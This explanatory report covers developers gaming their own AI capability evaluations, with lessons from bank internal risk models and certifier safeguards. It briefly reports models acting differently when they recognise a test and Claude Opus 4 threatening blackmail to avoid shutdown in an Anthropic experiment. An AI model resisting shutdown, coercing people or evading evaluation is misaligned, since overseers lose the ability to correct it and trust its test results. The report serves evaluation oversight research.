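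Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out the level of autonomous research ability that would call for its stricter ASL-4 protections, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so well that most of these tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that level of ability, according to the system card (quoted in lifearchitect, *The Memo*, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers.

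Staff who use a model every day know things about it that no benchmark can measure, but there were only 16 of them, and they work for the company whose release depends on the answer. The system card also reports staff estimates of how much the model increased their productivity. These ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 gave an estimate and only one said 700%, leaving that person out would cut the mean to about 115%.

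Mowshowitz criticised this approach in *Claude Opus 4.6*, although he agreed that Anthropic could release the model under its existing ASL-3 protections and thought other companies' systems were worse. He argues that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that it has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic's position makes sense if its tests can only rule out an ability, because a model that fails an easy task can't do a much harder one, but a model that passes might not be able to either. Such a test can't establish that a model has crossed the threshold, so the developer has to decide in advance what evidence would. As a precaution, Anthropic chose to publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, in line with a commitment tied to the higher threshold.

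A developer can also benefit from promising little. New York's RAISE Act prohibits a developer from breaking its own safety framework. Josephine Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that this rewards companies for writing frameworks they can easily comply with. A company that promises only to "consider the results carefully" can't be caught breaking its word, unlike one that promises to hold back a model scoring 50.

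Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its tests internally, while Anthropic also publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks. They accept that developers may have good reasons not to treat a single number as binding. A weak test shouldn't force a decision that all the other evidence contradicts. But a certifier would then need to see the other evidence and know when the developer decided to give it more weight.

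### Stopping when the score is right

A developer that controls the schedule can keep testing until it gets a result it likes. Suppose the biology model's true score, averaged over all the questions that experts might write, is 52. A random set of 100 questions has about a 31% chance of producing a score below 50. If the developer writes a new set after each unwelcome result and stops at the first score below 50, its chance of succeeding within three sets is:

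1 − 0.69³ ≈ 0.67

The last set of questions might be good, and an assessor who reran only that set would probably reproduce the score. The assessor would need the dates and results of the earlier runs to see the problem.

Motivated judgment can have a similar effect even if nobody plans to get a low score. A team may look for bugs in the scoring code after an unexpectedly high score of 57 but accept a 42 without checking. Checking a surprising result is sensible, but a team that checks only high scores will fix the mistakes that raised the score and leave in the ones that lowered it. A record of the repairs would show this pattern, if the developer kept one.

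### Publishing one result out of many

The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now run by the company Arena. Users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the leaderboard converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers had privately tested many variants of their models and could choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract adds that the model Meta made public after these tests took second place.

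Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is partly luck, because it depends on which users voted and what they asked. If the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

expected best of 27 scores ≈ true score + 2σ

To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% confidence intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

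Arena's *Our response* points out that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between 1052 and 1069 is within normal statistical noise. But a developer that can see both scores and publish only one can still benefit from that noise.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. The paper's simulation is hard to interpret because it shows a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another. The first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the margins of error on the two identical copies suggest. Arena's simulation found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Arena says this gain shrinks towards zero as people continue to vote on the published model.

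Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also distinguishes between choosing a lucky score and choosing a better model. If Meta's 27 variants really differed in quality, some of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one would be real, and helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine other models between them, although some of that difference may also be luck.

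Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product. Arena denies favouring large developers and says that anyone can test multiple variants when capacity allows. Since the dispute, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* has provided for labelling scores from before a model's release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

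A separate problem was that the Llama 4 version Meta entered in the Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Even a perfect evaluation of the entered version would not have measured the model available to users.

On a dangerous-capability test, a developer would choose the lowest score. Suppose again that the biology model's true score is 52, and that the developer writes 27 different sets of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lowest of the 27 would typically be around 42. A developer that published only that set could describe it accurately and in full, and its report would still be badly misleading. (Running the same 100 questions 27 times would produce less variation, because a model tends to get the same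 questions right each time.)

Developers can also influence what outside evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Brundage and colleagues note that people with only public information usually can't tell whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings.

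### Telling gaming from honest error

A certifier can rarely tell why a developer made one questionable choice, but the pattern across many choices is more informative. Suppose an evaluation involved ten decisions on which reasonable experts could have gone either way. If the developer made each one independently and without regard to the result, eight or more would favour the developer only about 5% of the time. Researchers have looked for similar one-sidedness in banks' internal models.

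Even if a developer's recorded choices mostly favor one result, that does not prove gaming. Motivated judgment would produce the same pattern, and a shortage of time might too, since a plain prompt, one attempt and a basic harness take the least work.

Timing is probably the best evidence of intent. If the developer had already seen the model score 57 and then reported 42 as its best effort, an innocent explanation would be hard to find. If nobody had run the stronger version, the 42 could come from inexperience. The developer's work on benchmarks it advertises may also show that it already knew of a stronger method.

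The certifier can refuse a certificate without deciding whether the developer weakened the test on purpose, because a weak test is poor evidence either way. Intent matters more for deciding how closely to check the developer's next evaluation. A team that made an honest mistake will probably adopt the better method once shown it, but a team that was gaming the test can still exploit eight other design choices.

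## What happened when banks designed their own risk models?

Large banks have calculated part of their own capital requirements since the late 1990s. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and a bank with riskier assets needs more of it. If its supervisor approves, a bank can measure that risk with its own statistical model, called an internal model. The bank then designs the test and benefits from a low result, much like a developer testing its own AI model for dangerous abilities. But banks also keep records of actual defaults and trading losses, so economists have been able to check whether the internal models overstate or understate risk.

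### Why regulators let banks use their own models

The first Basel rules, from 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, however likely the company was to default. Riskier loans in the same group earned more interest but needed no extra capital, so the rules encouraged banks to make them.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and tied the risk weight to that estimate. A bank has its borrowers' accounts and payment histories and often knows their managers. A supervisor could hardly know as much about thousands of companies. Schuett and colleagues similarly argue that a developer's own staff are most likely to understand elicitation.

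Unfortunately, a lower estimate also saves the bank money. Under the Basel minimum, the capital for a loan is:

capital = 8% × risk weight × size of loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, show that if a bank lowers its estimated default probability for a typical loan in their data from 1.5% to 0.8%, the loan's risk weight falls from 90% to 75%. On a loan of $100 million, the required capital falls from $7.2 million to $6 million, although the borrower is no safer.

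The low estimate is also hard to disprove. Suppose a bank has 100 such loans and the true default rate is 1.5% a year. If defaults are independent, the bank has about a 56% chance of seeing at most one default in a given year, which looks consistent with an estimate of 0.8%.

### German banks' estimates for the same companies

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's phased introduction of Basel II as a natural experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted internal models for loans. Supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio, which took years. In the meantime, the same bank reported risk estimates for all these loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements for only some of them.

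A company that borrowed from two banks could have one loan for which the bank's own risk estimate determined the capital requirement and one for which it did not. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they determined capital. At the median estimate, this reduces the capital requirement by about 12.5 to 17.5%.

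The 45 banks' loans as a whole show a similar pattern:

| 2008 to 2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1 to 3.0% | 1.9 to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans the banks reported as safer defaulted more often. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that someone at the banks knew they were risky. Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under internal models by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

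The bias was larger in loans that banks made after the reform than in those they made just before it. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so banks don't seem to have lowered the estimates for loans they already held. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud. They think banks used their discretion, and they found a larger bias under the version of the rules that let banks determine more of the inputs.

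The models that determined capital were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk. A certifier could miss the same problem in the hypothetical biology test, which might correctly rank stronger AI models above weaker ones even though poor elicitation lowers every score by 15 points.

### Trading losses that exceeded the banks' own estimates

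A bank reports a value-at-risk (VaR) for its trading. At the 99% confidence level, the bank should lose more than this amount on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR figures and exceptions from 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, with 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. So for most of the period the banks, if anything, overstated their risk.

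The study tested whether a bank had more exceptions after its equity fell, when new capital would be expensive and a low VaR would be most useful. A fall of one standard deviation in equity was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Greater risk-taking alone can't explain the increase, because a bank that doubles its bets should also double its reported VaR and still have one exception in 100 days. The comparison also controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, the result means that the weaker bank understated its VaR by about 20%.

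The banks that lost the most equity in the crisis may still have been the ones whose models coped worst with it. To address this, Begley and colleagues used a regulatory cutoff. Banks with five or more exceptions in a year face closer scrutiny and may need more capital. A bank already likely to cross that line has less to lose from another exception, while its model is probably not much worse than that of a bank just below the line. Banks heading for the stricter zone had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those below it. But the first group had only 24 observations, and a bank with a bad model would tend to have many exceptions in both periods. The link with equity is more convincing evidence. A later paper by Sizova, using a larger data set, also reports evidence of underreporting.

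### Fifteen banks that shared loans

Banks often make large loans jointly, in groups called syndicates. US regulators collect each bank's risk estimates for these loans. Plosser and Santos compared the estimates of 15 banks from 2010 to 2013, covering 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers.

The study compared each bank's estimate of a loan's default probability with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital relative to their risk-weighted assets tended to report lower probabilities, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point difference in the capital ratio. The relationship was stronger for large loans and for private companies, where banks have more room for judgment.

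An estimate below the median can still be accurate, and Plosser and Santos say they measured bias relative to other banks rather than accuracy. Behn and colleagues had data on actual defaults, so the two studies support each other.

The two studies differ on which loans show the most bias. In the German data it was loans to the safest borrowers, and in the US data it was loans to the riskiest. Both papers explain their result by the same curve, on which the risk weight rises steeply at low default probabilities and then flattens. The German study argues that a small change to a safe loan's estimated default probability saves a lot of capital, and the US study argues that a risky loan needs a bigger change to save the same amount. Since the curve can be used to explain opposite results, it doesn't explain much. The difference may come from measurement, because the German study used proportional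 differences and the US study used percentage points, which tend to be larger for risky loans.

### Could the differences be innocent?

Some differences between banks' risk estimates are surely legitimate, because lenders can know different things about the same company and modelling involves choices. For example, banks typically base their value-at-risk (VaR) estimates on one to three years of past prices. After a calm year, a bank that uses one year of data will report less risk than a bank whose three years of data include an earlier crash, and both can defend their choice.

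Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found in *Banking on Disagreement* that lenders disagree about the same loan partly because of their credit models and partly because of incentives or access to private information. Loans with more disagreement of these kinds carried higher interest rates, even after the researchers controlled for borrower and loan risk. This suggests that the disagreement contains some information, which a regulator would lose by forcing every bank to report the same number.

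Plosser and Santos tested several other innocent explanations. The pattern also appears when the same bank's capital changes over time, so a generally relaxed attitude to risk at low-capital banks doesn't seem to explain it. The pattern remained when the study controlled for how selective each bank was, to account for the possibility that low-capital banks choose to lend where they are more optimistic than their competitors. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, as if the people setting the rates knew things that the reported estimates left out.

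In Germany, defaults exceeded the estimates from 2008 until 2012, while the same banks' estimates for their other loans showed no such bias. A recession could explain the gap in 2008 and 2009, but it persisted through the recovery.

Any two banks can therefore disagree for innocent reasons, but those reasons don't easily explain why estimates are lower when a bank has more to gain. The evidence for this pattern comes from thousands of loans and can't show whether any single low estimate was strategic. A certifier with only one evaluation has the same problem.

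### The 1996 backtesting rule

Regulators expected this incentive from the start. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which uses an older spelling of Basel, requires banks to compare each day's VaR with the result of the next day's trading. Every quarter, the supervisor counts the exceptions in the last 250 trading days or so. The capital requirement is roughly the bank's VaR over a ten-day period times a multiplier, which depends on the count:

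| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If p is the true chance of an exception on any day, and the days are independent, the chance of staying in the green zone is the sum of the chances of having 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 exceptions:

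P(green) = Σ C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k), for k = 0 to 4

For an accurate model, p is 0.01 and the sum is 89.2%, so the bank still falls outside the green zone 10.8% of the time. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. Moving the green zone's boundary would reduce one error and increase the other, so the committee chose three zones instead of a single pass mark. In the yellow zone, the bank must show that its model is sound to avoid the higher multiplier. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

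These probabilities also show whether the multiplier takes away the gain from underreporting. The last two columns below assume that trading results follow a normal distribution and that the supervisor always applies the listed multiplier:

| Days the model really covers | Chance of staying green | Average multiplier | Capital compared with an accurate bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 3.05 | 100% |
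| 98% | 43.9% | 3.32 | 96% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 3.63 | 96% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 3.84 | 95% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 3.94 | 91% |

At 97% coverage, the reported VaR is 19% too low, and the average multiplier of 3.63 makes up most but not all of the difference. At 95%, the bank is almost certain to leave the green zone and still holds 9% less capital than an honest competitor, because the multiplier stops at 4. Begley and colleagues add that the penalty comes later, when the bank may find it easier to raise capital. The multiplier is therefore a weak deterrent by itself. The supervisor also investigates and can withdraw permission to use the model, which banks probably fear more.

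Exceptions also tend to cluster, because a market that is volatile one day is often volatile the next. A sound model can therefore produce several exceptions from one event. The Basle Committee recognised this and asked banks to document and explain every exception. Some exceptions are caused by a fault in the model, such as a coding error, while others are bad luck.

Banks could also influence what counted as a loss. VaR measures the risk of the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that many banks tested it against profits that included fees and trading during the day. If a bank with a VaR of $9 million loses $10 million on its positions but earns $2 million in fees, it records a loss of only $8 million, and the day does not count as an exception. The study found that this practice could lead supervisors to accept faulty models.

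International rules still include backtesting. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now covers tests of individual trading desks, where a problem is harder to hide among the bank's other results.

### Common portfolios and the output floor

Regulators can also give several banks the same portfolio and compare their risk estimates. The UK's Financial Services Authority did this in 2012 with a hypothetical set of loans and, according to Plosser and Santos, found that banks differed in their estimates of both default probabilities and expected losses after default. The US data on shared loans allow a similar comparison with real borrowers. These comparisons don't require waiting for defaults, so they work even for loans that almost never default.

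Comparing each bank's risk estimate with the median identifies unusual estimates but doesn't show which are right. If every bank underestimates the risk, the median is too low as well. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks may start to report what they expect the others to report, which would make the estimates agree without making them more accurate. A bank could also be more careful with a hypothetical portfolio than with its own loans.

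The output floor limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulator's standard method would give. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. The EU's 2024 banking law phases the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. In the US, federal agencies proposed new capital rules for banks of all sizes in March 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *bank risk* page.

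The floor does not correct underestimates that stay above it. In the loan example, the weight fell from 90% to 75%, and the standard weight for a company without an external rating was 100%. A bank holding only such loans would still be just above the 72.5% floor. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under internal models and 61.6% for those under the standard method. If the standard method would also have given the first group 61.6%, the models produced about 80% of the standard figure. The floor would then have left the requirement unchanged, even though actual defaults implied 76% more capital.

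A higher floor would catch more of this, but it would also bring back the problem with the 1988 rules, which required the same capital for safe and risky loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, nevertheless see advantages in simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets without weighting them for risk.

### What would carry over to AI evaluations?

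An exception for an AI evaluation would be a result that the developer had said was unlikely. For example, the developer could state before release that it is 90% confident nobody will get the model above 50 on the biology test within six months. The certifier could keep some questions secret and run the best methods that outsiders discover. A score of 57 in that period would be an exception. This would turn the elicitation track record proposed earlier into a number that a certifier could test.

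The main difficulty is the small amount of data. A developer that releases five models a year and makes four such predictions for each has 20 observations, compared with a bank's 250, so it would need more than 12 years to collect as many as a trading desk does in one. Predictions made at 90% confidence are easier to test with few observations than those made at 99%, because exceptions are more common. Suppose the certifier investigates after five or more exceptions in a year's 20 predictions. A developer whose 90% claims hold 90% of the time would face an investigation in about 4% of years. If its claims held only 70% of the time, it would avoid investigation in about 24% of years. These figures assume that the predictions are independent, but one bad elicitation method could cause exceptions in all four predictions for a model, much as one market crash produces several exceptions for a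 bank.

Testing safeguards would provide more data. A developer could predict what share of dangerous requests its filter will block, and a certifier could check the prediction by sending the filter hundreds of test requests a week. Failures in real use are harder to count, because a developer may never learn that somebody got a dangerous answer, whereas a bank always finds out when it loses money.

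A certifier could use an openly available model as the common portfolio and ask several developers to each run their own biology evaluation on it. If one developer gets 42 and the others get around 57, the difference must come from the method, since the model is the same. The certifier could also ask each developer's graders to score the same set of answers. A developer might try harder on the shared model than on its own, so the certifier would need to compare the logs from both evaluations. The certifier should also include its own result in the comparison, because developers all benefit from low scores and their median could be too low.

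A floor would set a minimum level of safeguards that a favourable test could not remove. Suppose a company's previous model scored 55 after thorough elicitation, and its larger successor scores 42. The certifier could treat the new model as scoring at least 55 until the company explains the drop. Removing biology papers from the training data might be a legitimate explanation. Some floors could be based on the computing power used in training, which is harder to dispute but is a weaker indicator of what a particular model can do. As in banking, a floor would not correct an underestimate that was still above it, and it would sometimes require unnecessary safeguards for a harmless model.

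None of these devices could test the inference from an evaluation score to the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer estimates the chance that its model contributes to a biological disaster at 1 in 10,000 per year, and the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a disaster would be 99.9% likely at the developer's rate and 99.0% likely at the true rate, so a certifier could learn almost nothing from a clean record. At the higher rate, it would take about 3,000 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster.

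Even a good record on testable predictions might not last. From 2002 to 2006, the banks in the trading study averaged about one exception every three years, far fewer than an accurate model should produce. Over the next three years, they averaged about six a year. A developer's predictions could similarly hold for several weaker models and then fail for the first one that detects that it is being tested.

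## Which safeguards make a developer-designed test harder to game?

A certifier usually has to catch a weak test before the model's release, whereas a bank supervisor can wait for losses and compare them with the bank's predictions. One way to catch a weak test is to let outsiders read the developer's evidence and object to it. METR has reviewed evidence this way for OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies changed their tests and reports in response, but METR still had to accept several of their claims without verifying them.

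### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which an attacker could download and train to be more dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this training itself, in biology and cybersecurity, to see how capable the model could become.

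METR (2025) reviewed the method while OpenAI could still change it. It saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

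Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols. It mattered a lot because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for extra checks. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training on protocols with deliberate errors, which was closer to what ProtocolQA measures, and published data on refusals. METR had asked how biology and cybersecurity scores rose with more computing effort, but OpenAI showed this for only one test.

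OpenAI published which of the 17 recommendations it had adopted and which it had not. It counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented.

The sixth asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI first described a "holistic process". It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. In the hypothetical biology test, this would mean an assessor could examine everything about the score of 42 without knowing that the threshold was 50.

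OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper. The comparison covered OpenAI's response to the recommendation on thresholds, so readers lost some information about the one urgent point METR considered unresolved.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had more access at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below the company's autonomy threshold.

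METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities relevant to Anthropic's thresholds. Another was that METR had enough access to get results comparable to Anthropic's best.

One of Anthropic's checklist answers said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which assessors use as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This was presumably an honest mistake, but an assessor who simply filed the completed checklist would have missed it.

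To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic made similar changes the following year. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points about Claude Opus 4.6. Three weeks after the review began, Anthropic sent a revised report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues.

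METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company used to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. The key question asked whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

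Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Three thought a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five but apparently not with the others, which is like checking for bugs only after an unwelcome score. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

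METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research in a key field. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate by itself, so a certifier asked to certify the evaluation rather than the model would have had to refuse. A certifier working before release would also have lacked the evidence from public use.

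Anthropic could have vetoed both of the 2026 reviews, but it let METR publish them, with one minor issue reworded to reveal less about the model's training.

### What each safeguard would add

METR was good at finding errors in what the companies gave it. It could do much less about what they left out or had never tried. Six safeguards would help with this, and each has gaps:

| Safeguard | Gaming it makes harder | Gaming it leaves | Main cost |
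|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and thresholds registered in advance | Moving the threshold, or stopping at a good score | A weak plan, or trial runs before registration | Less freedom to adapt |
| Tasks held by the certifier | Discarding awkward tasks, or tuning to known ones | Weak elicitation, or a high threshold | Experts to write and replace tasks |
| Independent re-elicitation | Plain prompts, few attempts or missing tools | Tasks that miss the danger | Weeks of specialist work |
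| Random checks | Wrong answer keys or biased grading | Anything missing from the records | Expert time for each item |
| Disclosure of every run | Publishing the best of many results | Hidden runs, or runs nobody made | Confidentiality and reading time |
| A second test by someone else | Narrow tasks chosen to suit the claim | Blind spots that both teams share | Almost a whole new evaluation |

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and none of these safeguards fully solves that.

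### Registering the plan

Before the first run, the developer would give the certifier a dated plan with the questions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold. The plan would also set out when testing stops and on what grounds the developer may remove a question. In the earlier example, the developer raised its chance of a score below 50 from 31% to 67% by trying up to three sets of questions. If the plan limits the developer to one set, the chance stays at 31%.

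But a developer can register a threshold that is far too high, or a plan with one attempt per question. It can also test the model privately, see what works, and then register the plan. The certifier should therefore ask for a record of earlier runs along with it.

Evidence on how well registration works for AI evaluations is still limited. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes defining in advance which results would cross a threshold as an eventual goal. The gpt-oss review shows that registration is of little use to outsiders if only the developer has the record. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from model to model. It recognises that this is difficult when new tests appear, so it suggests a compromise in which developers regularly update the thresholds and share them before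 any evaluation that uses them.

A plan can also prevent exaggerated warnings. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the UK institute's criticism that many tests for scheming lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept changing the scenario to close off the model's other options. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model might do, but readers can't judge how often the behavior would happen without knowing how many scenarios the researchers tried.

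The main drawback of fixing the test plan in advance is lost flexibility. A bug in the scoring code shouldn't stay just because it was in the plan. The developer should be able to make changes, provided it records the date and reason for each one and shows the certifier the results from before and after.

### Secret tasks and a second attempt at elicitation

The certifier could keep some tasks that the developer has never seen, so that the developer cannot discard them after seeing the results or train its model to do badly on exactly the topics they cover. METR similarly advised Anthropic to set aside some of its methods for assessing alignment and never use them to improve the model. Otherwise, a good result might show only that Anthropic had fixed the particular problems it tested for.

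As with FrontierMath's holdout problems, a small secret set can reveal only a large difference in scores. The certifier also has to protect the questions during testing, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually read anything sent to the model. Once the developer has seen the questions, the experts need to write new ones.

Secret questions do not help if the certifier uses the developer's plain prompt and single attempt. In re-elicitation, the certifier tries to get a higher score from the same model. This is how the assessor in the earlier example raised the biology test score from 42 to 57.

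However, that assessor made the mistake of spending a week improving its prompt on 100 questions and then reporting the score on the same questions. AISI warns that this can overstate a model's ability, because the prompt may suit those particular questions. AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and the final test. If the assessor had improved its prompt on 50 questions and scored the model on the other 50, a score of 57% would have had a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 71%. The assessor would need more questions as well as a better prompt to draw a firm conclusion.

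If a certifier tries hard to raise a model's score and it barely rises, that is only weak evidence that the model can't do much better, since the certifier may lack the developer's tools or experience. The work is also slow. AISI estimated that a standard assessment with manual elicitation takes one to two weeks, and the most thorough kind takes several. The people who can do it are scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers.

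AISI planned to start with low-effort automated tests and move to intensive ones only if the results were concerning or surprising. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute gives similar advice. This saves effort when the tester wants to find the danger. But if a developer has elicited the model's capabilities poorly, the score will be low and won't raise concern. A certifier should therefore also pick some reassuring results at random and repeat the elicitation for those.

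### How many random checks are enough?

A certifier can also draw questions and transcripts at random and have experts examine them. The certifier has to choose the sample itself, after the developer has submitted the records. If the developer knew which 20 items the experts would see, it could make sure those had no problems.

If a share f of the items is faulty, the chance that n random checks find at least one fault is:

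1 − (1 − f)^n

With 5% of items faulty, 20 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To reach 95%, the certifier needs 59 checks:

| Share of items that are faulty | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

If a certifier checks 20 items and finds no faults, it cannot conclude that the test has none. A test with 10% faulty items would pass such a check 12% of the time.

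The formula assumes a large pool, such as thousands of transcripts. In a test of only 100 questions with five faulty ones, each check removes a noticeable share of the pool, so 45 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Experts also overlook faults. If they recognise only half of those they see, 20 checks of a large pool have a 40% chance of finding one instead of 64%, and the certifier needs 119 checks to reach 95%.

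The certifier can save effort by checking the answers where grading errors would help the developer. On the biology test, the model got 42 questions right and 58 wrong. Its score could reach 50 only if graders had wrongly failed at least eight of those 58 answers. If they had wrongly failed eight, checking 17 of the 58 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling from all 100 answers would take 31 checks to give the same chance. The certifier should still check some of the answers marked correct, because checking only the failed ones would repeat the one-sided search for errors that the certifier is meant to prevent.

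Inspections of individual tasks have found many faults. As described earlier, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. At that rate, an expert who could recognise the errors would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one by checking five problems at random. Mathematicians contributed those problems, so a test that a developer wrote hurriedly before a launch could easily have as many errors.

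Reading transcripts can reveal problems such as a broken search tool or a refusal that graders counted as inability. But the transcripts may all look fine even if the developer understated the model's abilities by allowing only one attempt per question. A random check of 100 questions about laboratory protocols also won't reveal that the test has no questions about acquiring materials.

### Every run, and a second test

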